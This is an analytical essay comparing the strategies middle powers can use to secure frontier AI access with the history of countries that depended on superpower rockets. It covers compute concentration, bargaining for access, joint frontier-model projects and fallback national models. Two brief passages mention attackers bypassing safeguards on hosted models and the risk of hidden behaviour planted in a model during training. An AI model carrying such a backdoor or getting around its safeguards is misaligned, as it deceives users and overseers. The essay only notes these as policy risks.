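# Middle-power strategies for access to frontier AI, judged by the history of dependent space programs

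## What middle powers depend on, in launches and in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few firms in the United States and China build them, and almost every other country is a customer. These customers include rich or influential states, such as Japan, Germany, Brazil and India, that diplomats and scholars call middle powers. Since middle powers do not train such models, their access depends on what foreign firms will sell and what foreign governments will allow.

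Space flight once put many of the same states in a similar position. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed in January 1958. France became the third country to launch one on its own rocket in November 1965. Any other government that wanted something in orbit had to ask one of the two superpowers. The history of those requests now covers more than sixty years, long enough to see which bargains held and which countries went on to build their own rockets. It is one of the few ways to check the conflicting advice middle powers now get about AI.

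### What a country without a launcher had to ask for

A launcher is a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit. To reach a low orbit, it has to lift the satellite above almost all of the atmosphere and accelerate it to nearly eight kilometres a second. Much the same rocket can carry a warhead to another continent, which is one reason the states that had launchers guarded the know-how.

A country with a dependent space program most obviously needed someone to launch its satellites. If it could not yet build a satellite, or hoped to build its own rockets one day, it also needed technology transfer, which is the supply of designs, parts, licences or training that let the recipient make something itself. It needed a launch site with open sea or empty land in the direction of flight, because rockets drop their spent stages, and ideally one near the equator, where the Earth's rotation gives a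 rocket extra speed. Finally, it needed permission to use the satellite as it wished. A supplier state, meaning one whose government can permit, refuse or condition access, could agree to launch a satellite for research but object to the same satellite carrying paid telephone calls.

Canada's first satellite, Alouette 1, needed only part of this. Long-distance radio in the Canadian north relied on the ionosphere, an electrically charged region of the upper atmosphere that solar storms disturb, and defence scientists in Ottawa wanted to measure it from above. They took the idea to NASA at the end of 1958. The Canadians designed and built the satellite, while NASA supplied a Thor-Agena rocket and a launch site on the California coast, where rockets can fly south over the Pacific towards a near-polar orbit. Each side paid for its own share. Alouette 1 launched on 29 September 1962 and worked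 for ten years, although it was designed to last one.

Britain's first satellite, Ariel 1, had gone up on another American rocket five months earlier, but NASA built the spacecraft and British scientists supplied the instruments. So in the same year two close allies depended on the United States to quite different degrees, with Canada relying on it entirely for the rocket but very little for the satellite.

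Alouette 1 was also an easy case. NASA wanted the same measurements, nobody stood to lose money, and permission hardly came up. It is therefore weak evidence of how a superpower treats a satellite that would compete with its own.

### The layers of access to AI

Access to frontier AI comes in layers too, and a country can be strong in one layer and wholly dependent on others in another. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, therefore ask which capabilities a state controls, at which layer, and at what cost, rather than treating sovereignty as a single condition. Autonomy is best understood the same way, as the ability to act at a stated layer, for a stated purpose, without a supplier state's consent.

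Middle powers depend first on chips, because everything else in frontier AI runs on them. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), attributes over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, the chips and data centres that train and run models, to the American designer Nvidia. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Nvidia does not make its own chips. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, which makes it a chokepoint, a part of a supply chain with so few sources that whoever controls it can deny it to others. The US government's power over the chip supply rests on export controls, laws that require a government licence before goods, technology or services go to foreigners.

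The Chinese alternative to Nvidia is Huawei. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its share could be around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. A middle power that wants chips that the US does not control will therefore find few to buy.

The next layer is data centres, which governments can at least insist on having at home, as many do. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, the British government's plans sort compute into three tiers: publicly owned or allocated, privately owned but in the UK, and foreign, accessed through partners abroad. But a data centre at home can still rely on foreign chips and operators. American firms supplied all 38,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) that India's public AI facility held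 in early 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Abu Dhabi's "sovereign AI cloud" is located in Abu Dhabi, but Oracle operates it and its chips come from Nvidia.

That last case appears in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 184 government-backed projects kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. "Sovereign AI" is a loose label for a national effort to control some layer of AI, whether compute, models, data or their use. More than three-fifths of the projects in the index disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a national data centre mostly moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. Between April and August 2026, however, the share of projects with no disclosed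 foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent, though some of that rise may reflect partnerships that governments did not disclose.

Most people use frontier AI through the third layer, the hosted model. The model runs on its supplier's computers, and users reach it over the internet. Hosted access is quick, needs no hardware, and gives a country the best models, but the supplier can switch it off. In June 2026, a US export-control directive led Anthropic, a leading American developer, to disable its two most advanced models for all users worldwide.

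Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights, or parameters, for anyone to download and run. These are the numbers that training produces. No government can remotely disable a copy on a ministry's own machines, but the ministry needs enough machines for inference, which means running a trained model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips, and serving a whole civil service would take many more. Open-weight models also perform worse than the best hosted models, a gap that Woodward and Rogoyski call "real but narrowing" on cyber tasks.

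The strongest open-weight models now come mostly from Chinese companies, but governments have built mostly on American ones. Of 25 national model projects that disclose which model they started from, CNAS (2026) counts 14 that use Llama, from the American company Meta. It puts the American share of all foreign open-weight models adapted by such projects at three-fifths. The supplier cannot control a copy once it has been downloaded, but the developer may decide not to publish the next version, or its government may not allow it to.

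People are the hardest layer to assign to any one country. Woodward and Rogoyski put research staff at a quarter to half of the cost of developing a frontier model, and they note that money alone does not buy the know-how that the leading laboratories have built up. Governments cannot license researchers for export as they can chips. The United States does not hold this layer securely either. The Stanford figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite show that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in 2025 alone. Middle powers may have more room to act here than in any other layer, though it is unclear how much skilled researchers can do without compute.

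The top layer, and the one governments like to talk about, is the rules for how a system behaves in their own country. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) describes an American offer that lets partners decide how to configure the systems and what rules govern their use, while the chips, frontier models and cloud services underneath remain American in origin or under American control.

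### How much compute the two supplier states have

The newest figures come from Epoch AI's work on customs records, published in October 2026. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18 percent for all other countries.

The American lead is growing. According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, the United States accounted for 78 percent of the compute that countries acquired in the first half of 2026. The report also puts China's share at about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of their computing power, because many of China's chips are weaker models.

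Many writers instead use 90 percent for the two countries together, a figure that CNAS gives and Woodward and Rogoyski repeat from there. It comes from an older Epoch AI dataset of GPU clusters, in which about three-quarters of the performance was in the United States and 15 percent in China as of May 2025. The two datasets measure different things, so the drop from 90 to 82 percent doesn't show that middle powers have been catching up. They may just own more chips outside big clusters. China's figure is also uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

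The concentration is greater among the largest sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had three of the top 60 as of July 2026. A Huawei centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

These figures all show where the chips are. Figures for ownership give a similar picture. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But a government may have less power over a firm or a factory than either kind of figure suggests. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares the positions that a country's companies hold in the AI supply chain with those on its soil. Swiss-based companies hold nine positions, but Switzerland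 hosts only one. Vietnam-based companies hold one, and Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov point out that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to establish that the government has control.

### Who counts as a middle power

Writers on AI and writers on strategy use the term differently, and the choice changes which countries are on the list.

An older tradition classifies states by their overall strength. In 1986, the naval strategist J. R. Hill placed medium powers between superpowers and the small states that cannot protect their vital interests alone. His medium powers were France, Japan, India, Australia, Brazil, Israel and Britain. Under Hill's definition, a medium power also sees itself as powerful enough to run its own affairs and dislikes relying on a guarantor. Lau (2024) adapts this scheme in *Spacepower Strategy for Medium Powers*, but cautions that strength in space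 is separate from overall strength, so a medium power can be a great space power or barely one at all.

Chatham House similarly defines middle powers in AI as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still aim to influence how AI develops and who governs it. By this definition, a wealthy country that is content to be a customer is not a middle power.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines AI middle powers by their position. Such a country hosts no frontier developer, but its market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how others deploy models. Earlier usage reserved the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped that condition because it would have excluded Kenya and Nigeria, which are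 drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample. The sample includes all seven countries Hill listed, as well as Canada, Germany, South Korea, Singapore, Chile and Peru, which Hill did not list. It omits Saudi Arabia, but this is weak evidence that the country falls outside the definition, since the researchers chose countries partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read.

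France and Canada are hard to classify because Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues still class both countries as middle powers because, by outside estimates, neither company has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold for a "frontier model" in a 2025 California law. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10²⁵, above which it presumes that a model carries systemic risk. If hosting a developer above the EU threshold ruled a country out, one or both might no longer count as middle powers.

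Some national projects are far below both thresholds. South Korea's A.X K1, a state-backed model from a consortium led by SK Telecom, was trained on about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) and uses 33 billion parameters to process each one. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the California threshold.

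Britain is arguably another kind of boundary case. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and trains frontier models, but it belongs to an American company. A definition based only on where a lab is headquartered would make Britain a frontier state, but few in the British government would say they can decide who gets access to Gemini.

The test based on position is the most useful for the comparison with space. It defines a middle power as an economically or regionally important state that has no frontier AI developer, which includes France, Canada and Britain. The counterpart in space history is a state of similar importance that had no launcher when its program began. The two lists only partly overlap. France built a launcher early but, by this test, still has no frontier AI developer.

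### Launch dependencies and their nearest counterparts

| What a country without a launcher needed | Nearest counterpart in AI | Who holds the counterpart now |
|---|---|---|
| A launch on a foreign rocket | Hosted access to a frontier model | A few firms, mostly American; their governments can intervene |
| Parts | Chips | Nvidia and other US designers, with TSMC as manufacturer |
| Designs | Downloadable weights | The developer until release, then anyone with a copy |
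| A launch site | Data centres | Mostly US firms, mostly on US soil |
| Training for its engineers | Skilled researchers and operators | No single state |
| Permission to use the satellite as it wished | Licence terms and export conditions | Suppliers and their governments |

These pairings are a hypothesis. They assume that losing the item on the left once hurt a country in much the way that losing the item in the middle would now, and that it pushed governments towards the same remedies. Some pairs already look weak. A launch happens once and nobody can revoke it, whereas a hospital or tax office may need its hosted model every day. Downloadable weights let a country run and adapt a model, but they do not include the data or methods that produced it, so they resemble a finished engine more than a set of drawings.

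Advocates have proposed four strategies for middle powers that depend on others for frontier AI. A country can side with a leading power, usually the United States, and bargain for access in return. It can build frontier models, at home or with partners. It can use several suppliers at once, with open-weight models on its own machines as a fallback. Or it can seek a share of control through joint institutions and common rules. Which strategy looks sensible depends on whether a supplier state would keep its promises in a crisis, whether borrowed technology tends to lead to independent ability or to longer dependence, whether several countries can build together what none could build alone, and whether paying into a shared project gives a country a real say in it. Advocates also disagree about safety norms, the rules and settled practices meant to prevent harm to others. Some expect a dependent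 state to help write them, while others expect it to accept whatever its supplier has decided.

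## The case for siding with a leading AI power and bargaining for access

The fullest case for siding with the United States comes from Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who studies the politics of AI. Leicht, Sam Winter-Levy, Liam Patell and Sarosh Nagar wrote *An Allied World on the American AI Stack*, a report on how the US government could promote AI exports to its allies. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* argues that middle powers should want those exports and sets out what they should ask for.

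### Why import frontier AI at all

Leicht argues that AI will make competition so tight that small differences in capability matter. This answers the objection that a country could reasonably settle for decent AI, much as most employers do without the most talented person in the world. High-frequency traders already spend heavily to gain microseconds, and Leicht expects similar pressure to spread to whole industries. Government offices may face so many AI-written filings and lawsuits that they cannot process them without comparable systems. Attackers will get near-frontier models by stealing them, bypassing the safeguards on hosted models, or downloading open weights, so a country that defends itself with weaker AI starts at a disadvantage.

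The economic argument is less certain than the security argument, because cyberattackers can use new models without waiting for factories to catch up. Talking to the podcast host Tom Reed in June 2026, Leicht granted that a few months' lead in research may matter little while a new product takes two years to leave the production line. The lead would count for more if factories became heavily automated, because the leader could patent discoveries first and start each round of testing earlier. How much a middle power should give up for access to the very best models therefore depends on how quickly the physical economy can put new research to use.

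Leicht thinks middle powers cannot realistically build frontier models. They lack the capital, energy, chips and talent, as well as the sales that would pay for the next model. Their most ambitious data-centre plans would at best match what the United States had a year earlier. The cheaper method that some governments hope will make all this hardware unnecessary would itself take compute to find, and the leading labs have found several new methods themselves. Leicht estimates that a joint frontier project by allied democracies would cost about $500 billion, but expects it won't happen.

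Leicht has another worry about national champions such as Mistral. A government that has put a few hundred million into one may keep waiting for results until it is too late to change course. It may also push ministries and companies to use worse tools so that the champion has customers. Leicht would support such firms modestly, without protecting them from imports.

The remaining option is to buy access. Most countries already do this, but in ways that Leicht considers too fragile. Developers of open-weight models can stop releasing them, and the young companies that sell access through subscriptions and APIs can change their prices, products and terms whenever they like. Leicht therefore wants governments to negotiate access for their whole countries.

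### What a country can bargain with

In a compute-for-access deal, a country offers land, power and permits for data centres in return for a promise of continued access to models. Speed is the most valuable thing it can offer. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. At an American site, a year's delay cost about $550 million out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, while doubling the price of electricity cost $441 million. Chips and other computing equipment account for most of the investment and cost about the same everywhere, so a subsidy has to be very large to change a company's decision about where to build. Shortening approvals would cost a government far less than such a subsidy.

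But many of the obvious candidates are slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and 24 in the United States, compared with 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates are rough, and the one for the UAE doesn't account for the war in Iran. The value of a host's offer also depends on how quickly US projects progress. In the model, Finland, Canada and India would become more attractive sites if US projects slipped by a year, and the United States would overtake even the UAE if its projects sped up by nine months.

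Hosting data centres does not secure access unless a contract guarantees it. Leicht proposes framework agreements between governments and major developers that would supply models directly to the state and set minimum guarantees for contracts with private companies. OpenAI's "Stargate" deals with individual countries are a start, but most are too narrow to supply a whole economy. The UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal came closer before it stalled.

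The right contract terms depend on what the supplier might do. If it raises prices or sells a weaker version, the customer needs to be able to switch. Leicht would therefore avoid data-centre deals that tie a country to one model provider, and would have the country own the software that connects models to its systems. A supplier short of capacity might ration access, diverting chips to its own training runs or to domestic customers. A country can't stockpile AI output as it can oil, so the remedy is to buy inference from several places and keep some compute within its borders.

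An outright cutoff is the hardest case. Leicht recommends secure domestic facilities for national-security uses and a weaker developer in a closely allied country as a reserve, but thinks that a country which ran its whole economy this way in peacetime would go broke. Contracts also help least here, because a developer can't promise that its government will let it keep serving a customer.

A country is in a better position to bargain for access if the supplier state needs something from it. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht advises governments to look for sectors that better AI depends on to produce practical results. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea and Japan are strong in robotics, Israel and Singapore have valuable data, and Germany and Japan have large manufacturing industries.

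The argument for factories is that AI multiplies the capacity a country already has. If AI made every factory three times as productive, an ally with ten factories would add the equivalent of thirty to the American side in a contest with China. Leicht expects the United States to offer model access and protection in exchange for that added capacity.

But German factories are not a chokepoint in the way ASML is, because the United States can buy from other countries or build its own factories, possibly with AI's help. Reed's summary of the interview concedes that the United States would still have more leverage, and a reason to re-industrialise and cut its partners out. Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency* (2026) also considers industrial AI the most realistic opening for middle powers, but warns that China is already strong there. The paper advises middle powers to focus on uses where security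 and reliability matter more than cost.

The last instrument is fast adoption. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Adoption also helps a country bargain, because developers have a reason to keep serving a profitable market even if its regulations are costly to follow. Leicht told Reed that adoption also requires flexible labour markets. If governments protect existing jobs, companies may fall behind foreign rivals and then lay off far more people at once.

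But the more a country's hospitals, banks and ministries rely on a foreign model, the more a cutoff would hurt the country. Lawfare predicts that this reliance will give supplier states more leverage. In a cutoff, the developer would lose only one of its national markets.

### Chatham House's conditions

Chatham House describes four paths for middle powers: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share capabilities with other countries, or hedge among several suppliers. None of them involves building a frontier model alone. Leicht's plan combines the first two, which Chatham House treats as alternatives. In Chatham House's account, a state that aligns avoids the expense of developing a niche. It commits fully to the American or Chinese ecosystem and expects guaranteed access, preferential treatment and lower costs in return.

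Chatham House thinks siding with a superpower suits countries that face acute security threats, have limited technical capacity or already have close ties to one. It cites the UAE, which offered capital and energy, as an example of alignment from a position of strength, and calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". The drawbacks are considerable, however. The superpower's priorities may change, the junior partner may have to adopt standards it dislikes, and the rival bloc may deny it technology and market access.

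The conditions that Chatham House sets are meant to make such dependence deliberate:

- **Written terms.** A bilateral agreement should specify each side's obligations, guarantee access, settle who controls data, and state when either side may suspend the arrangement.
- **Domestic expertise.** The country needs people who can integrate, monitor and evaluate foreign systems. Without them it can't tell whether it is getting what it paid for, or replace a supplier.
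- **A way out.** The government should watch for growing risks and keep options for leaving if circumstances change radically.
- **Early bargaining.** It should use its location, market and energy to win concessions when it aligns.

Leicht agrees about the timing and expects terms to get worse as AI becomes more important. Keeping a way out is a more difficult condition to meet, because a partner earns preferential treatment by committing fully, and the more fully it commits, the harder it is to leave. A written suspension clause does little to help a country that has no second system ready to use.

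### Siding with China

Middle powers could strike the same bargain with Beijing. Leicht still thinks America should be their preferred partner, despite recent turmoil, but accepts that some countries will do well by playing the two off against each other. *How Can the Middle Powers Avoid Getting Trounced*, an essay from the research group Forethought, questions why middle powers should keep sending AI chips to America or backing it diplomatically and militarily if it refuses them its frontier models and China does not. It argues that they should be willing to switch if the American offer falls short of what their national security requires.

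China's most attractive offer at present is its open-weight models. European companies already use them, and they run on Nvidia chips that a country may already own. Chatham House also suggests working with labs such as DeepSeek on smaller, more efficient models. China could later supply data centres as well. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht imagines governments that fail to secure compute in time and then accept Chinese-built infrastructure on poor terms. Some countries with urgent needs have already accepted ruinous conditions under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas construction programme.

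A threat to switch completely to China is not very believable for now, because Huawei's output is so small that China could hardly equip several large economies at once. Switching also would not remove the risk of coercion, since China has repeatedly restricted exports of critical minerals to pressure other countries, as Lawfare points out. Using downloaded Chinese weights is a more credible move, but it involves little siding with China because the user doesn't have to promise anything in return.

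### Who gains from a deeper partnership

In October 2026 the competition economist Cristina Caffarra attacked this strategy in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*. She was responding to Leicht's essay "Alliance Engine", which extends the bargain to industry. American labs would supply the models, European manufacturers would supply data, factories and expertise, and the two sides would share the gains. Caffarra agrees that industrial AI is an important opportunity for Europe, but asks whose compute it will run on and who will keep the profits. She also rejects the label "middle power" for Europe because she thinks it makes Europe a supplicant before negotiations begin.

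Her main argument is about outside options, or what each side could do if the deal broke down. Before signing, a manufacturer can choose among several models. Once it has deeply integrated one, that model has access to the manufacturer's processes, trade secrets, prices and customer contracts, and runs on compute bundled with the model. Leaving would disrupt the manufacturer's whole business, while the lab would still have other customers, so the lab can demand better terms. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

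A long-term contract is meant to secure access, but Caffarra (2026) argues in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* that such contracts are almost never enforceable, because circumstances change. She cites European companies that built businesses on American search engines and app stores. They expected fair treatment because an app store needs apps, but with two app stores and two million apps, each company had little bargaining power.

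The precedent applies well to companies that are easy to replace, but less well to ASML, which has no competitor for its most advanced machines. Most European manufacturers are somewhere in between, and a government negotiating for all of them would have more bargaining power than any single app developer had.

"Alliance Engine" already contains a reply, which Caffarra quotes and summarises before rejecting it. Leicht argues that integration makes both sides dependent. American companies would lose by breaking the bargain because they need European sites for data centres they cannot build at home and want a share of the industrial growth. Allies with manufacturing capacity could "gain leverage over America's AI industry in return". Leicht therefore wants governments to encourage joint ventures with the labs and relax rules on industrial data, but concedes that hosting foreign data centres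 is not a geopolitical strategy by itself.

This answers the charge that Europe would have nothing to bargain with. It is less convincing about what happens ten years later, when the lab may have learned much of what it needed from the factory and the factory still needs the model every day. Leicht's better defence is the advice in *Import Imperatives* to own the connecting software and keep models replaceable, because that preserves the option to go elsewhere, which Caffarra says will disappear. The partnership could stay reasonably fair if replacing a model after years inside a company's operations costs a modest amount, but if it costs a great deal, Caffarra is probably right about who will end up with the profits.

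### What must be true for the strategy to work

One assumption behind the strategy is that suppliers seldom cut off useful partners. Leicht calls a complete cutoff a "nuclear option" that would ruin the supplier state's credibility and its companies' business. Yet the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's two most advanced models affected every user, including useful partners. Washington lifted the controls at the end of the month, but days later Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models and that the Commerce Department could still withdraw access. Meanwhile, Anthropic and the administration were continuing a programme meant to give 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to one of the models. According to Lawfare, the administration has also tied access to unrelated trade demands. Useful partners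 may well keep their access most of the time, but they could still face interruptions and growing demands in return.

Being useful must also give an ally influence over the terms of access. The UAE is the encouraging case, since the Trump administration scrapped a rule limiting chip exports partly to make a deal with it possible. But the UAE had money and energy that American companies wanted at the time. Leicht, in *Forging a Pax Silica*, accepts that leverage lasts only as long as allies can produce something America wants. Allied governments must also be able to withhold it, which is far from certain when a private company owns the asset.

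Even then, the United States can retaliate outside AI. Leicht told Reed that the US might answer an allied frontier project with tariffs or by cutting intelligence cooperation, which would hit European governments especially hard because of the war in Ukraine. It could respond the same way to a threat over chip-making machines. A partner that relies on American protection may therefore have little say over the terms of its access to the models, even if it is indispensable to the AI supply chain.

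## The case for building frontier models at home or with partners

A country that has little say over the terms of its access to frontier AI can try to build its own models. It might do so for any of three aims, which differ widely in cost. It may want to match the best American models, to keep a weaker model in reserve in case the best ones become unavailable or too expensive, or to have models that work well in its own languages and industries.

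Serving local languages and industries is the cheapest aim, and it doesn't require training a model from scratch. HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia built its Arabic models on Meta's Llama 2. Swiss developers built their own open model, Apertus. Taylor and Tan (2025) describe how computing centres and cloud firms from Norway to Australia pooled machines to offer it free to users. But a model can be good at Arabic or Romansh and still be no substitute for a frontier system in cyber defence.

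Official programmes often mix the aims. For its Frontier AI Grand Challenge, the European Commission asked for a model of at least 400 billion parameters that would outperform state-of-the-art systems. According to CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*, applicants also needed expertise in every official EU language, and the winner would get up to 2.5 percent of the EU's shared supercomputing resources for a year. That could be enough to train a good multilingual model, but probably not one that keeps up with those from the leading American labs.

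### Why Leicht rejects a cheaper version

The most detailed plan for matching the frontier is *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026), although Leicht advises middle powers to bargain for access instead. The plan responds to the June shutdown of Anthropic's best models and assumes a worst case, in which the best models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and no bargain can bind an erratic US government. A country without its own frontier model would then be at the mercy of whoever has one, and building one would be worth almost any sacrifice.

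Most governments would look for a compromise, usually a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. Leicht thinks this fails whether or not Washington cuts off access to the best models. If it does, followers can no longer study them or distil them (train a new model on an existing model's answers). If it doesn't, a country does better to import them and spend its money on adoption.

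Leicht added in the 80,000 Hours interview with Reed that an independent follower would cost almost as much as a frontier lab and never have the best product to sell. Washington would also object if the follower released its weights, because any dangerous capability would reach everyone within months and American companies would have only those months to profit from each new model.

This argument leaves out a third possibility, that access comes and goes. The June shutdown lasted weeks. A country with intermittent access can still observe the frontier for most of the year, so it can keep following, and a reserve is useful to it when access stops. Leicht's argument is therefore strong against followers as a route to parity but much weaker against them as insurance. Leicht grants that followers reduce American developers' leverage and let users adapt models privately to sensitive data.

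Other advocates of a joint project think that even a failed attempt at the frontier would be worth something. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, call the investment "not all-or-nothing", because it would bring researchers home, produce good datasets and leave governments better able to use AI. They agree with Leicht, however, that only frontier-competitive models would make the project's members less vulnerable.

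### What $500 billion would buy

Leicht estimates the cost of a four-year project as follows.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to limit domestic opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented compute and repurposed public supercomputers, until the data centres open | $25 billion |
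| Buying out about half of the existing middle-power AI sector | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The chips would need five to six gigawatts of power. Their number is a guess at how many one major American lab already plans to add. The project would serve fewer users than such a lab but might need more compute for research. Leicht, who is not a chip specialist, claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

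Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading computing cluster of 2028 will cost about $21 billion, less than a tenth of Leicht's figure for chips and data centres. Much of the difference is in scope, since their figure is for a single cluster, while Leicht's covers four years of experiments, training and the project's own coding agents. Abecassis and colleagues also hope that new methods will save money, and point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. Leicht would copy the American labs' methods, because nobody has yet reached the frontier any other way.

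The staff budget is large because recruits would give up shares in American labs. It covers about seven founders, 150 senior researchers, and 3,000 others at over $3 million each per year. The budget allows $10 billion for the senior researchers over four years, but at the $5–8 million each per year that Leicht suggests, they would cost at most $4.8 billion. The high pay is meant to acquire know-how, since people who leave a lab take its methods with them. Leicht calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage" and expects it to get harder as labs share less internally.

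If all went well, the project would have its first model soon after its first data centres opened. That model would be a few months behind the leaders, and a frontier model would come about two years after launch. The project would then need customers. Leicht expects governments to buy first, and accepts that they might have to push private companies to follow.

European governments have so far agreed to nothing close to this scale. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced on 2 December that seven EU countries and the European Commission would pool public computing and private investment in a research laboratory called the European Future AI Initiative. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts its initial funding at just over €1 billion, roughly a four-hundredth of Leicht's total. The EU also wants to co-finance seven "gigafactories",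 but at the minimum size reported in McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), even these would hold less than a quarter of the chips.

### Who would join

Leicht's ideal coalition is the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan, with Taiwan if possible. Together they could afford to build frontier models. But Britain, Japan and South Korea still have fairly good relations with the United States, which could offer any of them data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for staying out. Leicht therefore expects a realistic project to start with Canada, as much of Europe as will join, and perhaps Australia and New Zealand.

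Members would pay in at the start and could not get their money back, so that leaving would be expensive. Founders would run the project like a private lab and be free to make their own decisions. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to speak to the founders on its behalf, so that ministries could not interfere directly.

The project would also depend on the United States for almost all its chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", a threat to withhold ASML's machines, raw materials and, if East Asian members join, memory chips. The threat would also target Nvidia, which needs those supplies and could lobby Washington to let chip sales continue. Without Japan and South Korea, the threat would depend largely on ASML's machines.

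Replying in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj suggests forming the same coalition but first using its chokepoints to bargain for access. If the bargaining worked, it would save $500 billion. If it failed, the members would have learned, before spending that money, whether they could stick together, which is the hardest part of both plans. Bargaining first makes sense unless delay is costly, and Leicht thinks a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost. A coalition that had already backed down over access would also find it harder to make a credible threat over chips.

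Leicht doubts that any treasury would now pay its share of the project, but would support going ahead if governments wanted it and the United States either blocked access deals or restricted chips even for data centres in allied countries. The June shutdown did not meet these conditions. Leicht calls it a "red herring" because American customers lost the models too. Axios' later report that Washington was blocking allies specifically is better evidence for the project.

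### The case for a model that trails the frontier

*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, argues for the second aim. The taskforce had decided that a national "BritGPT" was a poor use of public money. The essay still gives priority to access to American labs' models. It proposes a state-backed model as an "always-on fallback" if that access were severely limited, not as an attempt to rival those labs.

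The main precedent is South Korea's steel industry. In 1969, the World Bank advised South Korea to put machinery ahead of steel because the country had no iron ore, a small home market and an efficient competitor in Japan. The US Export-Import Bank then declined to lend to POSCO, the planned steelmaker. South Korea built it anyway, and by 1981 the World Bank called POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer. *Against Comparative Advantage* concludes that countries partly create their strengths through their choice of investments, which economists call dynamic comparative advantage.

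One success cannot show how often such attempts succeed, and the best steel mills probably improved much more slowly than frontier models do. The precedent better supports acquiring a skill a country lacks than expecting to overtake the leader.

A trailing model would be more useful for some kinds of work than for others. *Against Comparative Advantage* holds that for most productive uses a country needs a capable foundation model (a general model that others can adapt) but not the best one. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* gives manufacturing, healthcare and shipping as examples, and makes an exception for military uses in which milliseconds matter. A frontier model matters where a rival can exploit a small gap in capability, as in national security and markets where the leader takes most of the business. If that kind of competition spreads as widely as Leicht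 expects, a trailing model will be useful for much less.

The essay argues that the fallback is most needed in those same competitive domains, even though a trailing model would still be at a disadvantage there. But that model should be compared with what the country would otherwise have during a cutoff, which might be a Chinese open-weight model. *Against Comparative Advantage* points out that researchers cannot yet reliably rule out hidden behaviour planted in training. A hospital scheduling appointments could perhaps accept that risk, but a defence ministry probably could not. Some developers are also releasing less than they did. Meta withheld its Muse Spark model partly on safety grounds, and Alibaba kept two recent Qwen models closed.

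The proposed lab would also serve particular languages and sectors. Companies would contribute private data and build specialised systems on the national model, much as SoftBank, Sony and Honda support Japan's initiative. A better reserve would also help in negotiations, because an American supplier cannot charge as much when the customer has a tolerable alternative. This partly answers Caffarra's worry about customers who cannot leave, provided companies keep their systems ready to switch.

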